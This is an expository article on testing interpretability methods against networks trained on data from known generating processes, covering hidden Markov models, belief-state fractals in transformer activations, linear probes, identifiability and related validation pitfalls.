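# Validating interpretability methods against models of known generating processes

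## Testing a method on data whose source is known

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. A language model, for instance, contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts them slightly over an enormous number of examples until the model predicts the next word of a text well, so no engineer designs the procedure that the finished weights carry out. Interpretability researchers build tools to recover that procedure. They might conclude from one of these tools that a particular pattern of internal numbers stands for "this text is in French".

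Checking such a report is harder than producing it. An experimenter can test a claim about a model's behaviour by editing the prompt and seeing whether the answers change. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe how the language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small function, randomNum, in 26 of 30 answers. They suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" misled the model. When they renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, which showed that the names mattered. The test did not show which of the model's internal numbers carried the mistake, and there is no known correct answer against which to check a claim about them.

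Researchers without a reference rely on indirect signs of quality. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, liken this to judging a clustering when the true groups are unknown, and they cite several studies that found common measures of explanation quality unreliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no widely accepted standards for evaluation and leaves open whether explanations of a network's mechanism have an objective ground truth. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that if anyone had the true explanation of a model, it would already be the good explanation, and there would be nothing left to evaluate.

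To test an interpretability method, a researcher writes a small random process, generates data from it, trains a network on the data and applies the method to the network. The random process is called the *generating process*, and its known structure is the *ground truth*. The researcher scores the method by comparing what it recovers with the ground truth.

### A source with two hidden states

A common choice of generating process is the hidden Markov model (HMM). It moves at random between states that an outsider cannot see, and at each step it emits a symbol that an outsider can. Two tables define it. The *transition matrix* holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and the *emission matrix* holds the probability of each symbol in each state. Here is one with two states and two symbols, which emits first and then moves:

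| Current state | Next is state 1 | Next is state 2 | Emits A | Emits B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the long run this process spends three quarters of its time in state 1, and 35% of its symbols are B. Suppose an observer who knows both tables sees a single B. State 2 emits B four times as often as state 1 does, so the B is evidence for state 2, which also tends to persist. The probability that the next symbol is B therefore rises from 35% to about 47%. Good prediction depends on tracking the *belief state*, the probability that an ideal observer assigns to each hidden state after the symbols so far. The test is whether some trace of the hidden states appears inside a network trained only on the symbols.

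Some researchers merge the two tables. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses one matrix per symbol. Each entry gives the joint probability of emitting that symbol and making a given move. In the example above, emitting B in state 1 and moving to state 2 has probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

HMMs are less restrictive than they look. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) notes that any probability distribution over sequences can in principle be represented as a *generalised* HMM, a wider family that includes ordinary HMMs. But nobody can write down the HMM for English, and *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) remarks that language models would be unnecessary if somebody could.

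### Activations, probes and dictionaries

Most interpretability methods analyze a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally for a given input. Current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a transformer maintains a *residual stream*, a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. In the small transformers that Shai and colleagues trained, this list has 64 entries.

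A *linear probe* is a regression from activations *a* to a variable *b* whose value the researcher already knows. It consists of the matrix *W* and offset *c* that bring *Wa* + *c* as close as possible to *b* across many inputs. Data from a known source suits this method well because the source supplies the labels the probe needs. A good fit shows that a simple formula can recover the variable from the activations, but not that the network uses the variable.

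A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that works without labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and its users hope that each direction will represent one concept. Clustering, a cruder method, sorts activations into groups of near neighbours, and the researcher treats each group as a candidate state.

### One test from start to finish

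Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, ran a test that contains every step in a simple form.

1. Write the generator. This one has four hidden states and six symbols. From state 1, for example, it stays put with probability 0.70, moves to state 2 with probability 0.20 or state 3 with probability 0.10, and never jumps to state 4. There are three versions of the emission matrix. In the "easy" version state 1 emits its favourite symbol 78% of the time, in the "medium" version 45%, and in the "hard" version 24%, so that the symbols hardly betray the state.
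2. Sample the data: 1,200 sequences of 40 symbols for training and another 250 for validation.
3. Train a network, here a two-layer transformer, to predict the next symbol.
4. Check that it predicts nearly as well as possible. A known generator makes this easy, because the researcher can compute the loss of an ideal Bayesian predictor and subtract it from the network's loss. Training stopped once the gap fell below 0.02 nats per symbol (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). All 15 networks, five for each version, got there.
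5. Apply the method. In this case it is clustering, with four clusters, on activations from the residual stream.
6. Align the output with the truth. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 3 may well correspond to state 1. An algorithm known as Hungarian matching finds the best one-to-one pairing on one part of the data, and the pairing then stays fixed.
7. Score the result. On fresh sequences, counting how often each cluster follows each other cluster gives a recovered transition matrix. The score is the average KL divergence between its rows and the true rows, where zero means identical. It came to 0.114 in the easy version, 0.221 in the medium and 0.360 in the hard.
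8. Compare the score with a control. After shuffling the recovered labels, the easy version scored 0.379, far worse than 0.114. But the same pipeline on an *untrained* transformer scored 0.120.

The method recovered the transition matrix in the easy version, but it did nearly as well before the network was trained. Anyone who stopped at step 7 would have attributed that success to training.

Researchers can use the same set-up to compare methods. Abdullah X repeated the clustering on the output of a sparse autoencoder and got 0.117 in the easy version and 0.258 in the medium version, so the autoencoder did not help. The test used one small autoencoder with fixed settings, so it is weak evidence about autoencoders in general.

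Researchers can also run step 4 and the later scores together throughout training. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) trained 16 transformers on a three-state HMM for 10 million steps each and tracked their gap to the ideal predictor and the error of a linear probe for the belief state. Both shrank steadily, roughly as power laws. Farrugia-Roberts notes that this correlation doesn't establish whether the better internal representation causes the better predictions.

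### Three things that go by the name of ground truth

In the test above, the ground truth is the process that generated the data. Researchers also use "ground truth" for the mechanism inside the network, which can differ from that process. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish between asking which features are responsible for the label in the data-generating process and asking which features influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model has learned the right relationships. One network trained on an HMM might track the hidden states, while another might use a summary of the last few symbols. Both could predict well, and a faithful method should give different results for them even though the same process generated their data.

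*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for methods that score the importance of input features, argues that ground truth from synthetic data is trustworthy only in combination with handcrafted models, because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Handcrafting a network's weights, or compiling a program into them, makes the mechanism known, but the resulting network is not the product of training. *Pando* (2026) compromises by fine-tuning language models to follow a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no rules. The rule is trained into the weights because a tool could simply read a rule in the prompt. This establishes which parts of an input should decide the output, but not how the weights implement the tree.

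Researchers often test sparse autoencoders on artificial activations instead of activations from a network. They choose some feature directions, add them in random combinations to make the activations, and check whether the autoencoder recovers the directions. They know the correct directions exactly because they chose them, but the test evaluates only the autoencoder.

Ground truth can also cover only part of the data. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary text while a hidden eight-state Markov chain pushed the model's activations in one of eight directions at each token. Jerpelea then trained a second model on the text. The ground truth for that second model covers the chain's state but not grammar, topic or anything else in the text.

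### What a bad score can mean

If the recovered structure does not match the known source, the network may not have learned that structure, the method may have missed it, or the score may be wrong. In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) uses "blame problem" for the uncertainty about whether the model or the method is at fault, and finds it in nearly every way of evaluating explanations, including the use of synthetic data. Inspecting the result does not help, because a broken method and a faithful method applied to a badly trained model can produce results that look the same.

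Extra measurements can help locate the source of a low score, as in the easy version of Markovian Circuit Tracing. Clustering identified the true hidden state 49% of the time, but an ideal observer who knows both matrices and sees the same symbols gets only 56% right. A linear probe on the same activations reached 55%. The network therefore contained almost all the available information, and the clustering method lost part of it, though less than the 49% alone suggests. Scores can also depend on the formula used, as Akhavan Rahnama warns that comparisons with ground truth are highly sensitive to the similarity measure and that two measures can rank different explanations highest.

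On the hard version, recovery was no better than for random labels (0.360 against 0.359), although every network had passed the 0.02-nat check. Passing this check doesn't show that the networks learned the hidden states. The published matrices imply that even a predictor with access to the true hidden state at every step would beat one that knows only the overall symbol frequencies by less than 0.02 nats, so a network that had learned only those frequencies would have passed. Abdullah X considers the failure compatible with a smooth internal representation that does not break up into four regions. It is also compatible with networks that learned very little about the states. A check on prediction therefore needs to compare a network's loss with that of a predictor that ignores the past, as well as with the ideal loss.

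Long training also does not guarantee that a network learns the ideal beliefs. Farrugia-Roberts continued one run to 100 million steps, and somewhere after 10 million the probe's error stopped falling, rose, and began to level off. One proposed explanation is that a finite transformer cannot represent the ideal beliefs exactly and settles on an approximation. If so, the remaining error comes from the network, and a better probe would not remove it.

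### Parameter recovery and a microprocessor

Scientists who fit statistical models to behaviour used tests of this kind before interpretability existed, and call them *parameter recovery*. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes simulating data with known parameter values, fitting the model to the simulated data, and comparing the fitted values with the true ones. If a simulated gambler has a learning rate of 0.2, the fitted rate should be close to 0.2. A weak correlation or a consistent bias suggests a bug in the code, which Wilson and Collins call fairly likely in their experience, or an experiment that provides too little information to estimate the parameters well. In their worked example, 1,000 simulated players each chose 1,000 times between two slot machines. The fit recovered the parameter that controls how random the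 choices are quite well for values between 1 and 10, but less well outside that range, a difference that a single overall correlation would have hidden.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) is a recent example, which tests a model of moral judgements about humanitarian aid. Nowak had "no answer key on real data", so he built one into 5.6 million simulated sessions before training. The model passed all sixteen checks set in advance, but it has not yet been trained on data from real participants.

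In parameter recovery, the fitted model has the same form as the generator, so a fitted learning rate can be compared directly with the true one. An interpretability test doesn't allow this direct comparison, because the method examines a network trained on the generator's data. That network has tens of thousands of weights even in the small case above, and none of them is "the probability of moving from state 1 to state 2". Even for parameter recovery, Wilson and Collins call success a best-case scenario, because the real process is probably more complex than any model of it. Karvonen and colleagues give a reason for similar caution about interpretability. Three kinds of tool, including sparse autoencoders, had helped investigators find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, but the same kinds of tool gave no measurable help with behaviours that arose naturally.

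The best-known test of this sort outside machine learning used the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, which engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip's 3,510 transistors as it started up three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall), then analysed it with methods used to study brains.

Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time and found 186 whose loss stopped exactly one of the games tested. These transistors carry out simple operations such as addition and have no special connection with any game, though a neuroscientist might be tempted to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel, but the known circuit shows that they do not directly control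 it. A standard technique for inferring which regions influence which found some of the real connections but missed others, including the influence of the accumulator, which holds intermediate results, on the registers.

In their last analysis, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Several components matched well, including one that followed the processor's clock and another that followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Although the matches were genuine, Jonas and Kording could not use them to explain how the chip processes information.

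## What the right answer is when the process has hidden states

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* scored a recovered transition matrix against the true one, as though a successful network should contain a copy of its generator. For a process with hidden states, that copy is only part of the right answer. The generator draws each symbol from a definite current state, but a predictor sees only the symbols. Even if it knows the generator's probabilities exactly, it must infer at every step which state the process is probably in. Shai and colleagues therefore distinguish learning the hidden structure, which happens during training, from inferring the current state, which happens anew in every sequence. The distinction comes from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems. One of its results is that predicting a process typically requires more structure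 than generating it.

The ground truth in such a test is the belief state, together with the rule for updating it after each new symbol. This has a practical advantage over a transition matrix, which is one object for the whole process, because the experimenter can compute the correct belief for every input and compare it with the activations for that input.

### Updating a belief by hand

Write the belief as a row vector η with one probability for each hidden state. Let T(x) be the joint matrix for symbol x introduced earlier, with the current state in the rows and the next state in the columns. After the symbol x the new belief is

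η' = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1)

where the final 1 stands for a column of ones. The product ηT(x) gives, for each state, the probability of seeing x and ending up there. Multiplying by the column of ones adds these numbers up, which yields the total probability of x, and dividing by that total makes the new belief sum to one. It is Bayes' rule, applied once per symbol. Before the first symbol, the observer's belief is the share of time that the process spends in each state in the long run.

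Shai and colleagues illustrate the rule with the Zero-One-Random process, which repeats a cycle of a 0, a 1 and a fair coin flip. Its states are S0, S1 and SR:

| Current state | T(0): to S0, S1, SR | T(1): to S0, S1, SR |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| S1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| SR | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2, 0, 0 |

An observer who arrives at a random moment starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose the first symbol is a 1, which S0 never emits. S1 always emits a 1 and then moves to SR, so it contributes 1/3 to SR. SR emits a 1 half the time and then moves to S0, so it contributes 1/6 to S0. This gives ηT(1) = (1/6, 0, 1/3), which sums to 1/2, so the new belief is (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the second symbol is also a 1, it can only have come from SR. The product is now (1/3, 0, 0), and dividing by 1/3 gives (1, 0, 0), so the observer knows the current state and will know every later one.

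Working through the other sequences in the same way gives seven possible beliefs for a generator with three states. In three of them, the observer is certain of the generator's state. The other four occur only before the observer has identified where the generator is in its cycle, which takes at most three symbols.

Some of these beliefs imply the same odds for the next symbol. The starting belief, the belief (1/2, 1/2, 0) after a 1 and then a 0, and the belief (0, 0, 1) after a 0 and then a 1 all make 0 and 1 equally likely. If the next symbol is a 0, however, the last two beliefs lead to different predictions. The process must be in S1 after 1, 0, 0, so a 1 comes next, but it must be in S0 after 0, 1, 0, so a 0 comes next. A predictor that kept only its odds for the next symbol would lose information it needs one step later.

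To predict as well as possible, a recurrent network must hold beliefs. It carries a single fixed-size state from one symbol to the next, and there is a theorem that, for optimal prediction, this state must contain everything the past reveals about the future. A transformer can read from all earlier positions at every step, so it could in principle recompute everything each time. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that it is much less obvious that a transformer must hold beliefs, and they treat this as a hypothesis to test.

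Good predictions can show that a network behaves as if it tracked beliefs about the hidden state, but they don't establish where those beliefs are inside the network or what form they take. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), for example, a transformer with 2.68 million weights was trained on hidden Markov models. Its uncertainty matched that of the exact Bayesian calculation to within 0.000075 bits on average for sequences up to the 20 steps used in training, and the average error was still small at 30 steps, at 0.0125 bits.

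### A fractal in 64 dimensions

Shai and colleagues chose a process called Mess3 for their main test. It has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C, one for each state. At their settings, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

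After a single A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first entry to about 0.97, while a B instead gives roughly (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). No sequence leads to certainty, and longer sequences keep producing new beliefs. Because the three probabilities sum to one, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each symbol shrinks the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and the next symbol shrinks that copy again, so the possible beliefs form a fractal. Mess3 is appealing because researchers can compute the fractal's exact shape from the generator before training a network, and few other hypotheses about the network would predict that shape.

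Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 for a million steps with a context of ten symbols, short enough that they could later run every possible input through the network. For each input, they recorded the 64 numbers in the residual stream at the last layer and computed the exact belief with the update rule. They fitted a linear regression to predict the belief's three probabilities from the 64 numbers. The regression's outputs reproduced the fractal when plotted in the triangle. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a typical point was around 0.02 from its correct position.

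They also examined checkpoints from throughout training. The fractal emerged gradually from a blur as the regression error and the network's prediction loss fell. They cross-validated the regression by fitting it on only 20% of the inputs and evaluating it on the remaining 80%. Across 1,000 random splits, the error was similar to that of the full fit.

The last check tests whether a regression with 64 inputs could produce the fractal from any activations. Shai and colleagues kept the fractal but shuffled which of its points belonged to which input. This left no relation to learn, so the regression's best prediction was always the average, and it mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. The regression therefore cannot impose the fractal on activations unrelated to it. The control does not show that training created the relation, because activations in an untrained network also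 depend on the input.

Cross-validation can fail to reveal that a regression relies on directions with little effect on the network's output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) re-analysed the same trained network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. Ordinary regression recovered the fractal almost perfectly along directions in which the activations hardly vary, and the fit generalised to held-out inputs. Yet changing the activations along those directions barely affected the output.

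Mess3 also has a weakness as a test for beliefs. Its next-symbol probabilities are a linear function of the belief. At these settings, the probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the first state. Anyone who knows the probabilities of all three symbols can therefore calculate the belief. A network that computed only these probabilities would still contain all the information in the fractal, so finding the fractal cannot show that the network tracks anything beyond the next symbol.

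### Beliefs that the next symbol does not reveal

To separate the two, Shai and colleagues used a process in which, as in Zero-One-Random, different beliefs imply the same odds. Random–Random–XOR, or RRXOR, emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. Then it starts over. Five hidden states are enough to generate it, but an observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs. Any two symbols are uncorrelated, so the structure appears only in combinations of three or more.

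One observer knows that a new cycle is about to begin, and another has just seen the first bit of a cycle. Both give even odds for the next symbol. After seeing that symbol, the second observer can predict the following one with certainty, but the first still cannot.

If the network stored only next-symbol odds, a regression could not tell these two situations apart. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of beliefs in the network's fitted representation and compared it with the distance between the true beliefs. The true distances explained 95% of the variance (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-symbol odds explained only 31%. Because the regression is fitted to the true beliefs, once it succeeds, the 31% mainly reflects how weakly beliefs and next-symbol odds are related in RRXOR. The main evidence is therefore the 95%, which next-symbol odds alone could not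 have produced in this process.

Unlike in Mess3, neither the last layer nor any other single layer represented the beliefs well in RRXOR. They appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one long vector. A reasonable explanation for the last layer is that it produces the odds for the next symbol, so by then the network can drop any distinction that does not affect those odds. In Mess3 every distinction affects them, so the fractal survives to the end. This does not explain why the middle layers also failed, and Shai and colleagues simply conclude that the belief is spread out across layers. A method that examines one layer at a time could therefore fail on RRXOR even though the belief is present in the network.

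A network also need not represent beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly, yet a linear map does not recover the beliefs from it. The theory identifies which distinctions a good predictor needs to preserve, but the finding that a regression can recover them from trained networks is an empirical observation about training.

### When no finite set of states will do

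So far the right answer has been a probability for each hidden state. But many different HMMs can generate the same process, and the theory is about beliefs over the states of the smallest generator, which is sometimes not an HMM.

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on Bloch Walk, a process that emits four symbols. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states generates it, although a single qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can. The data and the networks are not themselves quantum, but the most compact description of the sequences uses the mathematics of a qubit.

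In that description, the belief is a point in a disc instead of a triangle. The update rule keeps its form, except that the entries of η need not be probabilities and a different fixed vector replaces the column of ones. At one setting of the process, the point starts at the centre, where all four symbols are equally likely, and each symbol moves it 0.6 of the way to the rim in its own direction. If the same symbol appears again, the point moves to 0.88 of the way. No finite list of hidden states could serve as the answer key here, but the disc is easy to compute.

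Riechers and colleagues tested the disc against a model that conditions on only the last three symbols. That model has 64 states, as many as the residual stream has dimensions, so the network had room to represent it. They fitted a separate regression for each candidate and measured how well it preserved the angles between pairs of beliefs. R² was at least 0.99 for the disc and between 0.42 and 0.56 for the three-symbol model. A third process, Moon, has no finite quantum generator either, only a three-dimensional generalised one. For Moon, R² was again at least 0.99 for the minimal description, compared with 0.36 for the three-symbol model.

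The training curves for Bloch Walk support the same conclusion. The error of the fit to the disc fell by more than 80% within the first 20 to 40 epochs, while the fit to the three-symbol model stayed poor throughout. Transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design, learned nearly the same geometry, and untrained networks fitted it badly. These results are evidence against the idea that the networks merely memorise the last three symbols. They are weaker evidence against other approximations, because Riechers and colleagues tested only that one.

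### What a single attention layer can compute

Bayesian updating is recursive, computing each belief from the previous one. At each position, attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, instead forms a weighted sum of vectors from that position and all earlier ones in one step. A network with one attention layer therefore cannot follow the update rule as written.

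Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what it could do instead. Let S be the current hidden state. Their constrained belief is

Pr(S) + the sum, over all symbols z seen so far, of [Pr(S | z alone) − Pr(S)]

The calculation starts with the belief held before seeing any symbols, then adds up the shifts that each symbol would cause on its own. Older symbols should count for less because the state may have changed since. For Mess3, the shift from a symbol n steps back shrinks by the factor (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. 1 − 3x is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix and measures how much of the process's memory remains after each step.

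One of their settings has x = 0.15 and a probability of 0.6 for each state's own symbol, so that the factor is 0.55. The two rules then give these beliefs:

| Symbols seen | Exact belief | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) |
| A, A | (0.73, 0.13, 0.13) | (0.75, 0.13, 0.13) |
| A, B | (0.32, 0.51, 0.17) | (0.35, 0.53, 0.13) |
| A, A, A, A | (0.81, 0.10, 0.10) | (0.87, 0.06, 0.06) |

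A sum of separate shifts doesn't adjust for what the earlier symbols already established, so it overshoots when the symbols agree. In an endless run of As, the exact belief in the first state levels off at 0.82 and the constrained belief at 0.93. Over all possible inputs, these differences produce a fractal with a visibly different shape.

Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 and found that the residual stream activations formed the constrained fractal after attention and the exact one after the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. They plotted the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without using labels. They sometimes rotated the result slightly, but they did not fit it to the expected figure as a regression does. Using the directions of greatest variance also makes it unlikely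 that the fractals occupy only directions with almost no variance, the problem that Emneby and colleagues found with regression.

A method could recover the activations after attention without error and still get an imperfect score against the exact belief, because the exact belief is the wrong target for comparison at that point in the network.

The constrained update also implies that attention weights should fall off with distance by a factor of 0.55 per step, whichever symbols occur, and that the vectors attention adds up should point towards the corners of a triangle, one for each symbol. Both predictions held in the network.

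The constrained update also leads to a stranger prediction for x above 1/3, where 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5 the process never stays in the same state, so an A just before the latest symbol is evidence against the first state, and an A one step further back is evidence for it. A single attention head (one such weighted sum) cannot alternate the sign because attention weights cannot be negative, but two heads can if their vectors point in opposite directions. Networks with one head learned a distorted geometry and predicted worse. Two heads were enough to recover the right geometry, and their vectors were opposite, as expected. This is perhaps the study's most persuasive result, because the general claim that transformers represent beliefs gives no reason to expect it, while the constrained update predicts it.

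Piotrowski and colleagues report gaps in the account. The match is close when the probability of a state's own symbol is between 0.2 and 0.6 and gets gradually worse outside that range. (At the settings of the original Mess3 experiment, two As in a row push the constrained belief in the first state above 1, so it is no longer a probability.) For the first two positions in a sequence, the formula gives the input vectors the wrong sign, and the researchers do not know why. They also observed, but did not derive, how the feed-forward layer warps one fractal into the other.

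RRXOR is harder because the information lies in combinations of symbols. No symbol before the latest one changes the belief about the current state on its own, so a sum of separate shifts cannot track such a process, however well it describes Mess3. Deeper networks can combine the results of earlier layers. Piotrowski and colleagues extend the analysis to show that later layers refine the first layer's update, but their detailed formulas are for a single layer.

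Depth may not close the whole gap to the exact belief either. Farrugia-Roberts offers a geometric model to explain the late rise in probe error in the 100-million-step run. In this model, training moves the activations towards an arrangement that the network can realise, a short distance δ from the exact beliefs. While the activations are far from both, moving towards one also brings them closer to the other. The squared error eventually settles at δ², but if the path passes close enough to the exact beliefs on the way, the error first dips below δ² and then rises to it. Farrugia-Roberts devised the model about halfway through the run, and the error later levelled off as the model implied. However, a simple version of the model did not match the measured errors when fitted to them.

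### Ten dimensions or 242

Real data usually reflect several hidden variables at once, and an observer can represent its beliefs about them in more than one way. Take two variables with two values each, and suppose the observer gives the first value of one a probability of 0.9 and the first value of the other a probability of 0.6. If the beliefs are independent, the observer can store just these two numbers, which form a *factored* record. It can also store a *joint* record, which has a probability for each of the four combinations: 0.54, 0.36, 0.06 and 0.04. Both records support the same predictions. Each additional two-valued variable adds one number to the factored record but doubles the size of the joint record. However, only the joint record can express a correlation between the variables.

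*Transformers learn factored representations* compares these possibilities, a factored belief and a joint belief, using five independent factors: three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. At each step, every process emits one symbol, and the five symbols are combined into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data marks a token as a combination of five symbols. A factored belief needs two dimensions per factor, or 10 in total, while a joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

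Linear regression recovered the geometry of all five factors from the residual stream, but even a perfect fit would not, on its own, favour the factored hypothesis over the joint one. The belief about a single factor is a sum of entries in the joint table. Summing is a linear operation, so a linear probe would succeed whether the model represents the joint table or each factor separately.

A good fit to a single prediction supports a hypothesis only to the extent that the alternatives predict a worse fit, so an experimenter needs to work out what the alternatives imply to know how much support the fit provides. Doing this also shows which measurement would distinguish the hypotheses. Here, it is the number of dimensions over which the activations spread. A joint representation would need about 135 dimensions to cover 95% of the variance, and a factored one would need 10. The trained network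 needed 11, down from about 100 before training.

One objection is that the network in the main experiment could not have learned the full joint representation, because its residual stream had only 120 dimensions. But when the experimenters repeated the test with 480 dimensions, where the joint representation fits easily, the networks still learned the factored one. To check whether each factor has its own set of directions, the experimenters also varied one factor's symbols while holding the others fixed, and counted the dimensions that factor used. The five counts added up to 14, and all the factors together occupied 12. If the factors had shared many directions, the sum would have been far larger than the total, as it was before training. The factors therefore use nearly separate sets of directions.

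A factored belief loses no information when the factors are independent. It also loses none in a chain where each factor's behaviour depends on the symbols of the factors before it, as long as the observed token determines those symbols. Networks trained on such a chain also ended up using about 10 dimensions.

The experimenters then broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. Noise makes an observer's beliefs about the factors depend on each other. If a token looks implausible for one factor, it is more likely to be noise, so it is weaker evidence about the other four. Exact prediction now requires the joint belief, and a factored one is less accurate. The experimenters tried noise rates from 0.1% to 50%. At every rate, the networks first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more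 noise they slowly spread into further dimensions as training continued, and their predictions improved.

The paper calls this an inductive bias towards factoring, a preference that comes from the network and its training rather than from the data. The evidence for this is good, because the factored solution appears first even where it is not the best one. The right answer for validation can therefore depend on when in training one examines the network. At a noise rate of 50%, an experimenter would find the factored geometry early in training and something larger later, and both readings could be correct.

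For each of the five factors, the belief and the odds for that factor's next symbol determine each other, as in plain Mess3. The experiment therefore tests how networks arrange predictive information but, unlike the RRXOR experiment, not whether they keep more of it than the next token requires.

Recurrent networks also show the limit of comparing only two hypotheses. Small networks matched the factored prediction, with 10 dimensions covering about 95% of the variance. Larger ones, with 64 dimensions available, used around 16, and LSTMs departed from the prediction at even smaller sizes. Sixteen is much closer to 10 than to the roughly 135 dimensions of a joint representation, so the factored hypothesis fits far better, but neither hypothesis explains the six extra dimensions.

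## When two different answers count as the same

A method that recovers the right hidden states but numbers them differently is still correct. Other differences between a recovered structure and the true one are just as harmless but harder to recognise. For example, if the true variables are temperature and pressure, a method might return their sum and difference, which contain the same information even though neither is a temperature. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the training data could have distinguished the two pairs of variables.

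Statisticians call a structure *identifiable* if the data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possibility. This rarely holds exactly, so theorists usually prove that a structure is identifiable *up to* certain changes. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) builds its results on *observationally equivalent* models, which give all observable data the same probabilities, so no amount of data can distinguish them. An *equivalence class* contains all the answers that the permitted changes turn into one another. It is fair to require a method to find the right class, but not a particular member of it.

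### Three equivalence classes

Let z be the list of true variables, or factors, and ẑ the list that a method recovers. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, say that the method identifies the factors up to a class of functions if some h in that class satisfies ẑ = h(z) for every input. They describe three standard classes. Here is an example of each for two factors with the values (2, 5):

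| Class | Formula | Example | (2, 5) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling and rescaling | ẑ = PDz | (3z₂, −z₁) | (15, −2) |
| Any invertible linear mix | ẑ = Az + b | (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂ + 1) | (7, −2) |
| A separate invertible curve per factor | ẑⱼ = hⱼ(z_π(j)) | (z₁³, 2 to the power z₂) | (8, 32) |

The diagonal matrix D multiplies each factor by its own non-zero number, and the permutation matrix P reorders the results. A is any invertible matrix, b is a constant offset, and π is also a reordering.

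After relabelling and rescaling, each output is still a single factor in different units. Applying a separate curve to each factor also keeps the factors apart but distorts their scales, so a straight-line fit can understate the match. A linear mix (called *affine* when it includes an offset) keeps straight lines straight and preserves all the information, but a single output need not correspond to a single factor. Neither of these two larger classes contains the other, so a method can succeed by one standard and fail by the other. Each common score relies on one of these standards.

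*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes another class, in which groups of coordinates match but the coordinates within a group may mix. This class suits the experiment with five independent factors, because the axes within each factor's set of directions are arbitrary.

The acceptable amount of ambiguity depends on the use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider a linear mix of the true factors good enough for sorting inputs into two categories, because a straight boundary between the categories stays straight under such a mix. They require a factor-by-factor match for editing a single piece of knowledge. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) accepts a linear mix because the causal correction it computes is the same in any such coordinates.

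### Why data alone may not fix the axes

Suppose a process draws two independent factors from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, and passes them through an unknown function g to produce the data. The joint density of the factors is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

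and these are again independent standard Gaussians. A process that draws u₁ and u₂, rotates them back and then applies g produces exactly the same distribution of data. The same is true of every other angle. However many samples a method has, it cannot work out from them which axes the experimenter used.

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent sources from linear mixtures. For example, it can separate voices recorded by several microphones that each pick up a sum of the voices. Pierre Comon's 1994 paper *Independent component analysis, a new concept?* showed that the mixtures determine the sources, up to order and scale, unless more than one source is Gaussian.

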